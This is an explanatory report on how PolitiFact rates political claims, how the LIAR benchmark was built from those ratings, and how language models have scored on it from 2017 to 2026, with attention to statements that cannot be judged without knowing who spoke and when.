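# Language models as political fact-checkers on the LIAR benchmark, and the problem of speaker context

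## What the LIAR dataset contains and how its labels were made

LIAR is a public dataset of 12,836 short statements from American politics, each with a truth rating from the fact-checking website PolitiFact and a few details about who made the statement and where. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) introduced it as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing programs that try to tell true statements from false ones. The programs of 2017 were small classifiers that picked up patterns of wording. Researchers now run the same test on language models.

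A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It answers a question by continuing the text, and because its training text includes news, reference works and much of the web, the answer is often factually right. This makes it a possible fact-checker. To test how good it is, a researcher gives it the statements in LIAR and counts how many of its answers agree with PolitiFact. In this report, PolitiFact publishes a *rating*, LIAR stores that rating as a *label*, which serves as the correct answer, and the model gives a *verdict*. A high score means agreement with PolitiFact's journalists, so the way they reach their ratings matters as much as the statements do.

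### How PolitiFact settles a rating

PolitiFact started in 2007 as an election-year project of the *St. Petersburg Times*, a Florida newspaper now called the *Tampa Bay Times*, and won a Pulitzer Prize for its coverage of the 2008 election. The Poynter Institute, the nonprofit journalism school that owns the newspaper, has run PolitiFact since 2018. In *PolitiFact announces national partner network to cover critical midterm races*, editor-in-chief Sanders (2026) called PolitiFact the largest political fact-checking operation in the United States. It has only about 20 fact-checkers, according to *Everyone Needs a Fact-Checker* (2026), an awards entry on the website of INMA, a news-media trade association.

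PolitiFact describes its method most fully in *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, named after its rating scale. Reporters look for claims in speeches, transcripts, press releases, campaign brochures, television and social media, and readers send in suggestions. The staff can't check everything, so they pick the claims that seem most newsworthy. They ask whether a claim rests on a verifiable fact, which rules out opinions and leaves room for ordinary political exaggeration. They also ask whether it sounds wrong or misleading, whether it matters (an obvious slip of the tongue does not), whether other people are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical listener would wonder if it is true. They try to check both parties "without keeping count", but they more often check the party in power and people who repeatedly make attention-getting or misleading statements.

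LIAR contains claims that made a journalist suspicious or curious, so it is not a random sample of what politicians say and includes few claims that nobody would doubt. A model's score on LIAR is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on a whole speech, where most sentences are dull and many are true.

Once an editor approves a claim, a reporter tries to contact the person or organisation that made it. The reporter also looks at what other fact-checkers have found, searches the web and databases, consults experts, and looks for primary documents such as government reports. Every published fact-check lists its sources. The editors place the burden of proof on the speaker and rate a statement by what people knew when the speaker made it. If a model's training data covers later events, its rating could reflect information that the editors' rating excluded.

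The reporter suggests a rating and settles on one with an assigning editor, who then takes the piece to two more editors. The group discusses whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker offered evidence, and how PolitiFact has treated similar statements. The three editors vote, and two votes decide the rating. Louis Jacobson, PolitiFact's chief correspondent, told the journalism site iMEdD Lab that the reporter attends as an observer and that the editors usually reach consensus without a vote.

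The scale has six steps. LIAR's name for one of them differs from the name on PolitiFact's site.

| Rating on PolitiFact | Label in LIAR | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| True | true | Accurate, with nothing significant left out |
| Mostly True | mostly-true | Accurate, but in need of clarification or more information |
| Half True | half-true | Partly accurate, but missing important details or out of context |
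| Mostly False | barely-true | Has some truth in it, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| False | false | Not accurate |
| Pants on Fire | pants-fire | Not accurate, and ridiculous as well |

The steps on the rating scale do not all measure the same thing. Between True and Half True, editors mostly weigh what a statement leaves out. An ad in Florida's 2026 Senate race said that Senator Ashley Moody "cast the deciding vote" to block the release of the Epstein files. Moody had joined nearly all other Republicans in voting to set aside an amendment that could have released them. But Vice President JD Vance could have broken a tie and kept the amendment blocked, so her vote was not decisive. PolitiFact rated the ad Mostly False, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

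The two lowest ratings, False and Pants on Fire, both apply to wrong statements, and they differ in whether PolitiFact's editors find the claim ridiculous. Wang gives an example of each. Nancy Pelosi said that under the health care law "everybody" would have lower rates, and PolitiFact rated this False because even the study her staff cited suggested some people would pay more. Donald Trump, announcing a run for president, said that gross domestic product is never below zero. PolitiFact found that growth had been below zero 42 times in 68 years and rated the claim Pants on Fire. A model that has all the facts right can still confuse the two ratings.

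PolitiFact's procedure also changed during the years that LIAR covers. *Behind the Meter* (Adair, 2007), written by the site's editor in its first weeks, describes a reporter's recommendation going to at least two, and usually three, editors or senior reporters, who discussed it by phone. The site had no written definitions for its ratings at that point. Ten years later, PolitiFact described its early ratings as a "quick gut-check" and said that it wrote official definitions after critics called some ratings arbitrary. The definitions were in place by July 2011, when *Tweaking the meter* (Adair, 2011) announced that Barely True would become Mostly False. Readers had complained that the old name put too much weight on "true" for statements with little truth in them. PolitiFact kept the definition and applied the new name to its old ratings too, but LIAR still uses "barely-true" for the rating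 that the site now calls Mostly False.

More than one newsroom applied the scale in those years. Adair (2013) explained in *Principles of PolitiFact* that the *Tampa Bay Times* ran the national site while partner news organisations ran the state sites. The state sites follow the same principles.

The scale has not changed since 2011. PolitiFact was still issuing Mostly False and Pants on Fire ratings in the last week before the November 2026 midterm elections, and in the middle of that month Hine (2026) invited readers to vote for the year's most significant falsehood in *2026 Lie of the Year*. PolitiFact did lose a large partner, Facebook's owner Meta, which announced in January 2025 that it would drop its American fact-checkers. Sanders (2025) reported the decision with some bitterness in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact*.

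### What Wang collected

Andreas Vlachos and Sebastian Riedel published the first public fact-checking dataset in 2014, with 221 statements from PolitiFact and the British broadcaster Channel 4. Another dataset, Emergent, contained 300 rumours. Wang considered both too small for machine learning, which needs thousands of examples to find a pattern. To gather many more statements for LIAR, he used PolitiFact's API, which lets software download the site's data.

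Most of the statements date from 2007 to 2016. They average 17.9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so a typical entry is a single sentence. They come from news releases, interviews, campaign speeches, television ads, debates, tweets and Facebook posts, and the most common subjects include the economy, health care and taxes. Republicans account for 5,687 statements and Democrats for 4,150. Another 2,185 have no party, and many of these have no individual speaker either. For example, the dataset lists "Facebook posts" as the speaker of a false story about Republican senators pledging to abolish food stamps.

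Wang divided the statements into a training set of 10,269, a validation set of 1,284 and a test set of 1,283. A program learns from the training set. Its designers adjust its settings by checking it against the validation set, then report its score on the test set, which it should not have seen before. The number of rows varies between copies of the data. Buchholz (2023), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of GPT-3 in Detecting False Political Statements*, used 10,240 training and 1,267 test statements, 45 fewer than Wang's training and test sets combined. This difference is too small to change scores much, but it may partly explain a gap of a few tenths of a point between two published scores.

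The labels are fairly even in number, except for Pants on Fire, which has 1,050 statements. Each of the other five has between 2,063 and 2,638. This balance matters because a program can score well on a lopsided dataset by always choosing the most common label.

Some of LIAR's labels were converted from PolitiFact's Flip-O-Meter, which rates whether an official has changed position on an issue as No Flip, Half Flip or Full Flop. Wang turned these ratings into true, half-true and false. But the Flip-O-Meter measures consistency, and PolitiFact says that it passes no judgment on politicians who change their minds. A politician who has held a mistaken view for twenty years would be rated No Flip, which LIAR would record as "true". Wang does not give the number of converted labels, so it is hard to say how much harm they do.

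Wang also checked whether the rulings seemed right in a random sample of 200 PolitiFact reports. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the checkers could see PolitiFact's analysis, so they were testing whether each ruling followed from its report. That is easier than researching the claim afresh and arriving at the same rating.

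### One record, field by field

Buchholz prints a complete record from the training set. The statement is one that PolitiFact rated False.

| Field | Value | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 9616.json | The number of the entry |
| Label | false | PolitiFact's rating |
| Statement | "Latinos now make up the majority population in Texas." | The words to judge |
| Subject | education, legal-issues, population, states | Topic tags |
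| Speaker | roberto-alonzo | Who made the statement |
| Job title | Attorney | The speaker's occupation |
| State | Texas | The speaker's home state |
| Party | democrat | The speaker's affiliation |
| Credit history | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | Counts of the speaker's ratings |
| Context | a press release | Where the statement appeared |

Everything from the subject down is *speaker metadata*, which researchers can show to a model or leave out. The credit history takes up five columns, one for each rating except True. Wang gives Mitt Romney's as 19 Pants on Fire, 32 False, 34 Barely True, 58 Half True and 33 Mostly True.

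The counts in the Texas record are inconsistent as printed. Buchholz lists the five columns as barely true, half true, false, mostly true and pants on fire, which puts Alonzo's single count under half true and a zero under false. But Wang warns that the history includes the current statement, which is rated False, so the false count should be at least one. The likeliest explanation is that the printed table swaps the half true and false column names. If so, the one rating in Alonzo's history is the statement in question. Wang tells users to subtract the current statement before using the history for prediction. That would leave all the counts at zero, and the model would learn nothing about Alonzo from these columns. Without the subtraction, the history would reveal the label the model is supposed to predict.

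The record does not include the statement's date, which is needed to know what time "now" refers to. It also omits the evidence, such as census figures or expert interviews, which is in PolitiFact's article on its website.

LIAR-PLUS, which Tariq Alhindi and colleagues published in 2018, adds a passage of PolitiFact's reasoning to each statement in LIAR. *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2023) describes how the dataset's makers chose these passages. They used the closing section of each article, usually headed "Our ruling" or "Summing up", or the last five sentences if there was no such section. They then deleted any sentence that gave the rating away, such as "this statement is false", because a program could otherwise read off the answer. The remaining text was still written by someone who had already researched the claim, so doing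 well on LIAR-PLUS shows that a program can follow a fact-checker's argument, but not that it can find the evidence itself. A descendant, LIAR-New, has more recent statements, with notes on whether each one gives enough context to judge.

### Putting a model to the test

Researchers use language models on LIAR in two main ways, and Buchholz tried both. In *zero-shot* use, the model gets instructions but no examples from the dataset. Buchholz told GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to act as a research journalist, gave it definitions of the six ratings, and asked for a label and supporting evidence. In *fine-tuning*, the researcher trains an existing model further on labeled examples. Buchholz did this with Curie, a smaller OpenAI model, using five passes through the 10,240 labeled training statements. A fine-tuned model can learn PolitiFact's habits, such as how often it uses each rating, as well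 as patterns in which kinds of claims turn out false, while a zero-shot model relies on its earlier training and the definitions in its instructions.

The simplest score is *accuracy*, the share of statements for which the verdict matches the label. A program can score 20.8 percent on Wang's test set without assessing any statements, by always giving the most common label. Accuracy figures mean little unless they are compared with this *majority baseline*.

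*Macro F1* is harder to earn that way. For each label it combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the program's uses of a label that were correct, and recall is the share of the statements with that label that the program found. The F1 score for a label is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and it is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the six F1 scores, so the 1,050 Pants on Fire statements count for as much as any larger group. The majority baseline does badly here. For its one label it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.208, which gives an F1 of about 0.34. For the other five labels it scores zero, and the average comes to about 0.06.

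Wang reported only accuracy because accuracy and macro F1 were about the same for the models in the 2017 paper. The two measures can differ when a model avoids certain labels. A model that never predicts Pants on Fire loses little accuracy, since few statements carry that label, but it loses a sixth of the available macro F1.

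## What a score on LIAR measures, and how language models have scored

A score on LIAR measures agreement with PolitiFact's ratings, so it reflects truth only where those ratings are correct. If an editor rated a statement wrongly, a model has to repeat the mistake to be marked correct. All mismatches count equally, whatever their cause.

Some mismatches are factual errors. Buchholz cites a statement that Bernie Sanders voted against the Brady Bill, which introduced background checks for gun buyers. PolitiFact rated it Mostly True, but GPT-3.5 answered "false" on the grounds that Sanders had voted for the bill. It cited a PolitiFact article as evidence, but the title it gave contradicts PolitiFact's rating.

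Other mismatches are closer to differences of opinion. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023), Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain its verdicts. One of the researchers read 20 explanations for verdicts that disagreed with PolitiFact and found 13 reasonable. Often GPT-4 and PolitiFact both regarded the statement as a mixture of true and false, and a slight difference in emphasis led them to opposite verdicts. One reader's judgment of 20 explanations is thin evidence, but it suggests that some of the "errors" in a LIAR score are not mistakes about the facts.

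### Six labels or two

Researchers run the test in two forms. In the *six-way task*, the model has to pick the exact label. In the *two-way task*, researchers merge the six labels into two groups, and the model only has to pick the right group. Usually Pants on Fire, False and Barely True become "false", while Half True, Mostly True and True become "true". Some studies group the labels differently, so their scores are not comparable with the rest.

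The cut separates two labels that are close in meaning. A Barely True statement ignores critical facts, and a Half True statement leaves out important details. In the copy of the test set that Pelrine and colleagues used, the labels have these counts:

| Pants on Fire | False | Barely True | Half True | Mostly True | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 249 | 212 | 265 | 241 | 208 | 1,267 |

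Barely True and Half True together account for 477 statements, or 37.6 percent of the test set. For these, the "correct" two-way answer depends on how serious PolitiFact's editors thought each statement's omissions were.

The same counts give the majority baseline for each task. The three labels on the "true" side cover 265 + 241 + 208 = 714 of the 1,267 statements, so a program that always answers "true" scores 56.4 percent on the two-way task. On the six-way task, always answering Half True scores 265 / 1,267 = 20.9 percent. An accuracy of 60 percent would therefore be very high on the six-way task but poor on the two-way task.

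The baseline for two-way accuracy also depends on which statements a study uses. In the validation set, only 52.0 percent of statements count as "true". In *Unequal Verdicts*, a study of gender bias, Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) used the two-way cut and removed, among others, statements whose wording revealed the speaker's gender. That left 4,805 "true" and 3,438 "false" statements, for a baseline of 58.3 percent.

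### Near misses and wide misses

The six labels form an ordered scale, and accuracy ignores the order. Suppose that two models each judge six statements, one for each label.

| Label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | False | Half True |
| False | False | False |
| Barely True | Half True | True |
| Half True | Mostly True | Pants on Fire |
| Mostly True | Mostly True | Mostly True |
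| True | Mostly True | Barely True |

Both models match two labels out of six, so both have an accuracy of 33.3 percent. But each of Model A's four errors is one step from the label, while each of Model B's is three steps away. For example, Model B calls a Pants on Fire statement Half True and a Half True statement Pants on Fire. Accuracy ranks the two models equally, even though errors that large would make Model B a poor fact-checker.

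One remedy is to number the labels from 1 to 6 and average the distance between verdict and label over all N statements:

average miss = (sum of |verdict − label|) / N

Model A's average miss is 4 / 6 = 0.67 steps and Model B's is 12 / 6 = 2 steps. This measure treats all steps as equal, which is doubtful on PolitiFact's scale, where Pants on Fire differs from False in that the claim is also ridiculous. It also rewards answers near the middle of the scale. On the test set above, a program that always answers Half True misses by an average of 1.3 steps, compared with about 1.9 for random guessing.

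The two-way task also separates the models, since Model A gets five of the six statements right and Model B gets two. But a small error can lower the two-way score when a larger one does not. Model A's one error, calling a Barely True statement Half True, is a single step but crosses the cut. Calling a Pants on Fire statement Barely True is two steps off but would not lower the score, because both labels are on the same side of the cut.

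### Six-way scores from 2017 to 2023

Wang tested how well a statement's wording could predict its label. None of the 2017 programs could look up facts. The best text-only program was a convolutional neural network, which learns to detect short runs of words that help predict the label. It labeled 27.0 percent of statements correctly, against a majority baseline of 20.8 percent, a gain of about 80 statements out of 1,283. Adding all the speaker metadata raised its score by less than half a percentage point.

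Buchholz tested models trained on a large part of the web, and their scores were barely different from those of earlier models. Zero-shot GPT-3.5 scored 26.6 percent, and Curie, the fine-tuned GPT-3 model, scored 29.5 percent when given only the statements. For the same task, Pelrine and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a truthfulness score from 0 to 100 and divided that range into six equal parts. They also fine-tuned several older and much smaller language models, and one of these, DeBERTa, did best.

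| Program | Use of LIAR's labels | Accuracy, six-way |
|---|---|---|
| Always Half True | none | 20.9% |
| Logistic regression (Wang) | trained on them | 24.7% |
| Support vector machine (Wang) | trained on them | 25.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (Buchholz) | none | 26.6% |
| Convolutional network (Wang) | trained on them | 27.0% |
| GPT-4 (Pelrine and colleagues) | none | 28.1% |
| Curie (Buchholz) | fine-tuned on them | 29.5% |
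| DeBERTa (Pelrine and colleagues) | fine-tuned on them | 29.9% |

With about 1,270 test statements, chance can move a score in this range by roughly 2.5 points either way, so the table gives no good reason to rank GPT-4 above a 2017 network with no factual knowledge. Some of the lower scores also overstate the model's ability. XLM-RoBERTa, another model that Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned, scored 20.9 percent with a very low F1, so it had almost certainly learned to label nearly every statement Half True.

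GPT-4's score does not rule out that it had more knowledge of American politics than the 2017 network. The models trained on LIAR could also learn where PolitiFact draws the lines between its ratings, which probably explains why they score highest. Pelrine and colleagues also suggest that PolitiFact may not have applied the fine distinctions consistently. If so, more knowledge can raise a model's score only up to a limit.

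### GPT-4 on the two-way task

Pelrine and colleagues concentrated on the two-way task and tested GPT-4 in three ways. First, they kept the truthfulness score from 0 to 100 and counted anything above 50 as "true". Second, they used the same score with the cut-off that worked best on the validation set, which was 71. Third, they dropped the score and told GPT-4 to answer 0 for false or 1 for true.

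| Method | Accuracy, two-way |
|---|---|
| Always "true" | 56.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on two labels | 63.5% |
| GPT-4, score with cut-off at 50 | 64.9% |
| GPT-4, answer of 0 or 1 | 66.5% |
| ConvBERT, fine-tuned | 66.7% |
| GPT-4, score with cut-off at 71 | 68.2% |

GPT-4 improved modestly on the best earlier result Pelrine and colleagues found, which was 62 percent. It scored 8.5 to 11.8 points above the baseline, but ConvBERT, a model small enough to train on one graphics card, did about as well. GPT-4 gave no number for 69 of the 1,267 statements, mostly because they lacked context. Pelrine and colleagues filled in random answers for these to keep the results comparable with other studies.

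The cut-off of 71 shows that GPT-4 was more generous than PolitiFact. GPT-4 put too many statements into the "true" group, even though that group already includes every Half True statement. Raising the cut-off added 3.3 points of accuracy without giving GPT-4 any new facts. The improvement came from 1,284 labelled validation statements, from which the researchers learned how strict PolitiFact was, so 68.2 percent is not quite a zero-shot result. It may also have been slightly lucky, since ten repeat runs with the same settings averaged 67.4 percent.

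GPT-4 and the fine-tuned models also made different mistakes. Excluding the statements that GPT-4 declined to score, GPT-4 got 241 right that RoBERTa-large got wrong, and the reverse was true of 174. Pelrine and colleagues measured how similar each of these test statements was to the closest one in the training set. The statements that only RoBERTa-large got right tended to have closer matches, and some were nearly copies. For example, the test set has "Weve doubled the production of clean energy", and the training set has a claim about doubling the use of renewable energy. A fine-tuned model can get such a statement right by remembering the label of the similar training statement, so its score is a poor guide to how it would handle a new claim.

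The 0-or-1 prompt scored 66.5 percent with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023. When Pelrine and colleagues gave the same prompt to the June 2023 version, it scored 56.0 percent, slightly worse than the 56.4 percent for answering "true" every time. The June verdicts may still have been of some use, because a model that divides its answers between "true" and "false" can match that baseline and still distinguish true statements from false ones to some degree.

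When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out an analysis before giving its score, the March version reached 68.4 percent and the June version 64.9 percent. The gap shrank from 10.5 points to 3.5, so the June version had not lost the March version's knowledge. The researchers suspected that the 0-or-1 prompt was brittle because it demanded an immediate answer. A LIAR score applies to a particular version of a model with a particular prompt and cut-off, so a reader needs those details to interpret a claim such as "GPT-4 scores 66.5 percent."

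### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The six-way task is still hard for newer models. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna et al., 2025) tested 15 models on PolitiFact's full scale and concluded that the models need curated evidence to be reliable, even when they can reason at length and search the web.

Small models still do poorly on the two-way task as well. In *TRUST Agents*, Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues (2026) measured 58.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano in a zero-shot test, less than two points above the baseline. BERT, a model from 2018, reached 65.2 percent after fine-tuning, almost the same as the 65.0 percent that Pelrine and colleagues had measured. Much higher figures usually come from systems that look up evidence, such as the one in *Verify as You Go* (2026), which had F1 scores of 0.87 for real claims and 0.83 for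 fake ones.

*From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026) provides the best recent evidence of what larger models can do from memory. It mainly tests whether a model doubts a social-media post more when the poster has a lower-status job, but it also includes a test with no information about the poster. In October 2026, the researchers sent 800 claims to seven commercial models: three from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5), three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models had to answer only "True" or "False", without search and with step-by-step reasoning turned off or set low.

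AlDahoul and Zaki took their claims from LIAR-PLUS. They counted claims that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True as true, counted those rated False or Pants on Fire as false, and dropped those rated Half True or Barely True. They also kept only claims of 8 to 40 words and excluded any that were in the first person, began with "Says", or referred to an image. Each of these steps removes statements that are hard to judge in isolation.

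They reported *balanced accuracy*, the average of two shares:

balanced accuracy = (share of true claims called true + share of false claims called false) / 2

A model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, however many claims there are of each kind. Of the seven models, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 0.79, while GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest at 0.62 and 0.63.

These figures are not comparable with the six-way scores. A six-way score of 0.28 is a modest achievement because always guessing the most common label scores 0.21, whereas the baseline here is 0.5. The models also never had to place a claim in the middle of the scale, where the labels are hardest to tell apart, so 0.62 is a weak result. Even the two-way scores from 2023 are not a fair comparison, because 37.6 percent of the statements in that test set carry the two labels that AlDahoul and Zaki left out.

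GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 erred mostly on true claims, calling 68 to 70 percent of them false. Since their balanced accuracy was above 0.6, they must also have called more than 90 percent of the false claims false. Both models answered "false" to most claims, but more often when the claim was false, so they were not guessing at random. One likely reason for the bias is that many LIAR claims concern a state budget or a local job count from a decade or more ago, and a model that can't recall any support for a claim may doubt it. Answering instantly probably hurt their accuracy too, since writing an analysis first had helped GPT-4 a lot in 2023.

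GPT-5.4 mini was just as severe in a separate study. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) checked their method for scoring millions of posts on X against 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated between September 2022 and July 2024. The model scored each claim from 0 (not misleading) to 1 (extremely misleading), without web search. It gave claims that PolitiFact had rated True an average score of 0.66. The full-sized GPT-5.4 gave those claims an average of 0.37 and was better at telling the two ends of the scale apart.

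Because the scores ran so high, Chuai and colleagues counted a claim as misleading only if it scored above 0.86 with the small model or above 0.742 with the large one. With these cut-offs, the small model recognised 92 percent of the false or mostly false claims and 52 percent of the true or mostly true ones. The large model recognised 91 and 66 percent. Macro F1 was 0.698 for the small model and 0.725 for the large one. The researchers chose the cut-offs using the same claims they then tested the models on, which inflates both results somewhat.

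This sample also shows why the baseline matters. Of the 2,159 claims, 1,958 were false or mostly false, so a program that always answered "false" would be right 90.7 percent of the time. The recall figures imply that both GPT-5.4 models had an accuracy of about 88.5 percent, which is below that baseline. Macro F1 is a fairer measure here, because always answering "false" scores only 0.48.

GPT-4 leaned towards "true" in 2023 and GPT-5.4 mini towards "false" in 2026, so each needed a higher bar for the verdict it gave too often. The prompts differed, and Chuai and colleagues listed missing context and unverified claims as signs of a misleading post, so the wording may explain part of the reversal. Whatever the cause, researchers cannot assume that a language model errs in a known direction without checking that model and prompt against labelled claims.

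### Chains of models

Some developers divide fact-checking among several models, or several copies of one model, each passing its text to the next. Fernandez (2026), in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, built a chain of three. A Collector wrote a neutral report on the claim, an Evaluator wrote a critical assessment of the report, and a Decider, given only the assessment, chose one of LIAR's six labels.

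Fernandez ran the chain on 50 LIAR claims, ten for each label except True, using three OpenAI models. The verdicts clustered in the middle of the scale.

| Verdict | Share of claims with this label | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pants on Fire | 20% | 12% | 6% | 2% |
| False | 20% | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Barely True | 20% | 26% | 42% | 48% |
| Half True | 20% | 60% | 48% | 18% |
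| Mostly True | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| True | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the three models answered Mostly True, although a fifth of the claims had that label. Fifty claims is a small sample, but Fernandez repeated the test with 500 and got the same pattern. Of those verdicts, 62.8 percent were Half True and 28.6 percent were Barely True. A model working alone spread its verdicts more widely.

This limits the chain's accuracy. The larger sample had 100 claims for each of the five labels, so the chain could be right on at most 100 Half True claims, 100 Barely True claims, and the 43 or so claims that received some other verdict. That is about 243 out of 500, or just under 49 percent. The two-way task would not solve this problem, because the two labels the chain gives most often fall on opposite sides of the cut. Average miss would make the chain look better than it is, because verdicts in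 the middle of the scale are never far from the correct label.

Fernandez traced the problem to the Evaluator. He converted each text in the chain into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how far apart the texts for claims with different labels were. The distance stayed the same after the Collector's report and fell by 10.3 percent after the Evaluator's assessment. Critical assessments of a true claim and a false one tend to sound alike, and the Decider had only these assessments to work from. The size of this effect is uncertain. The paper's first version reported a drop of 41.7 percent, which Fernandez corrected after finding that some of the prompts were in Italian while the claims were in English.

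Changing the Evaluator's instructions gave clearer evidence. The most common verdict was Half True when Fernandez told the Evaluator to weigh points for and against a claim, Pants on Fire when he told it to give a score from 1 to 10, and False when he removed it. When he told the Evaluator to look for signs that a claim was credible, the verdicts moved to Mostly True and True.

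## Statements that cannot be judged without knowing who spoke and when

Of the 1,267 LIAR test statements that Pelrine and colleagues gave to GPT-4, 69 got no score. One of the researchers read all 69 and concluded that nobody could check them from their words alone. For example, "Pre-existing conditions are covered under my (health care) plan" is true of some politicians' plans and false of others'. A speaker's name can serve as evidence about a statement, and it can bias the judge. For these statements, the name is also needed to establish what is being claimed.

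### What a sentence leaves out

In the simplest cases, the missing context is who "I" refers to. Another of the 69 statements, "I said no to these big bank bailouts," comes from a television ad that Lloyd Doggett, a Democratic congressman from Texas, ran in October 2010. Doggett had voted twice in 2008 against the bank bailout, a $700 billion plan to rescue financial institutions called the Troubled Asset Relief Program. PolitiFact rated the claim True, as O'Rourke (2010) reported in *U.S. Rep. Lloyd Doggett says he voted against the bank bailout*.

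At least five other House Democrats ran ads with almost the same boast that season. FactCheck.org, another fact-checking site, reported in *Democratic Bailout Baloney* (2010) that none of the five had been in Congress when the bailout passed. A model could correctly give Doggett and one of these five different verdicts on the same sentence, and the difference would not be a sign of bias.

The five could point to a vote in January 2009 for a resolution to hold back the second half of the money, but the Senate had let the money through a week earlier, so their vote could not stop it. FactCheck.org judged the ads by what viewers would take them to mean, which was a vote against the bailout itself. PolitiFact's editors also look beyond the literal words. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact checking* quotes a principle that they should consider the remarks around a claim, the question that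 prompted it and the point the speaker was making, none of which LIAR stores.

A statement that uses a word such as "today" cannot be judged without its date. Another of the 69 statements says that the speaker's state has 60,000 fewer jobs "today" than in 2008, which can be true one year and false the next. The meaning of "The president campaigned against this type of legislation" depends on who is president. John Boehner said it about Barack Obama and a bill containing earmarks, which are sums that legislators reserve for particular projects, and PolitiFact's *Continuing kerfuffle over earmarks* called the claim accurate. In 2007 John McCain made a claim about earmark spending that would have been right two years earlier, according to *Pork data is past its expiration date* (Baumann, 2007).

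LIAR has no date column, and its other columns can suggest the wrong year. The validation file, *valid.tsv*, attributes "Under his leadership, more people in Wisconsin have access to health care" to Scott Walker. The statement comes from the 2014 campaign, when Walker was governor of Wisconsin, but the job column lists "Milwaukee County Executive", an earlier post. The venue sometimes helps identify the year. A speech at the Republican National Convention in Tampa, for example, must date from 2012.

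Some statements also cannot be judged without knowing the place they refer to. "Four out of 10 homicides are committed by gun in this city" cannot be checked without knowing the city, and LIAR records only the speaker's home state. In 2010 a newspaper quoted Kathy Castor, a congresswoman from Florida, as saying that she was "the only Democrat" to vote against the bailout. This is literally false, since Doggett and three other Texas Democrats also voted against it. Castor's office said the partial quotation had dropped some context, and PolitiFact rated the claim True on the reading that she was the only *Florida* Democrat, as Rosenberg (2010) explained in the site's article about her claim.

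The venue matters when a statement refers to the person addressed or to the speaker's surroundings. Judging "You said you would vote against the Patriot Act" requires knowing whom the speaker was addressing, and judging "Ive been here almost every day" (LIAR drops many apostrophes) requires knowing where the speaker was. LIAR's venue column may name a debate without naming the other participants.

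Some entries make no claim. "On banning earmarks" is a headline, probably from an article about Kay Bailey Hutchison, then a senator from Texas. O'Rourke's *U.S. Sen. Kay Bailey Hutchison voted against an earmark moratorium* (2010) describes how she voted in March 2010 to set aside a two-year ban on earmarks and supported a similar ban in November. PolitiFact rated this a Full Flop on its Flip-O-Meter, and LIAR converts that rating to "false". If the match is right, a model given only the words "On banning earmarks" must answer "false" to be marked correct, and that label records that a senator changed her mind. Roughly a third of the 69 statements are headlines of this kind, such as "On toll roads" and "On redistricting". Adding the speaker's name would identify whose position to look up, but not that the question was whether the position had changed.

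Speaker metadata also helps only if the program has other information about the speaker. Wang's 2017 network gained almost nothing from the metadata, which is unsurprising because the network had no access to Doggett's voting record.

### LIAR-New and its three groups

Pelrine and colleagues built a second dataset, LIAR-New, to measure how common such statements are. It has 1,957 statements that PolitiFact checked between the end of September 2021 and mid-November 2022. Most of GPT-4's training data was from September 2021 or earlier, so the model was unlikely to have seen the ratings. Newer models may well have seen them.

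Three annotators sorted the statements by whether anyone could judge them without further context.

| Group | Meaning | The researchers' example | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | The claim is clear, or the missing context does not make it hard to judge | At the press conference, Senator X said the earth is flat | 927 |
| Hard | Important context is missing, but a checker might still work it out | Senator X is against the $15 million cut | 581 |
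| Impossible | Nobody can recover the missing context, or there is no claim | The senator said the earth is flat | 449 |

The first example is Possible because a checker can find out whether Senator X has ever said such a thing without knowing which press conference it was. The last example could be about any senator in history.

Pelrine and colleagues admit that these definitions are imperfect. Taken to an extreme, the definitions would make every statement uncheckable without context, because a speaker might be describing an imaginary world in which the earth is flat. As a practical standard, they ask whether a model with general knowledge, given only the statement, could reasonably judge it.

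People disagree about where that line falls. In a first round with only two groups, two annotators disagreed on 72 of 200 statements (Cohen's kappa 0.31). The researchers then added the Hard group and a third annotator, and all three labelled everything again. There were still 342 statements, more than a sixth of the total, that one annotator labelled Possible and another Impossible. The annotators re-examined and discussed these, and settled milder disagreements by majority vote. The boundaries between the groups are therefore uncertain, but a group of 449 is too large for the problem to be limited to a few odd entries.

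### Scores by group

Pelrine and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the two-way task with the prompt that requires an answer of 0 or 1. They compared it with RoBERTa-large, which they had fine-tuned on the original LIAR with all six labels. Neither model was trained on LIAR-New.

| Group | GPT-4, accuracy | GPT-4, macro F1 | RoBERTa-large, accuracy | RoBERTa-large, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 91.0% | 73.7 | 79.4% | 57.3 |
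| Hard | 74.0% | 68.8 | 63.9% | 60.9 |
| Impossible | 71.0% | 58.5 | 83.6% | 71.5 |
| All | 81.2% | 68.8 | 75.8% | 64.0 |

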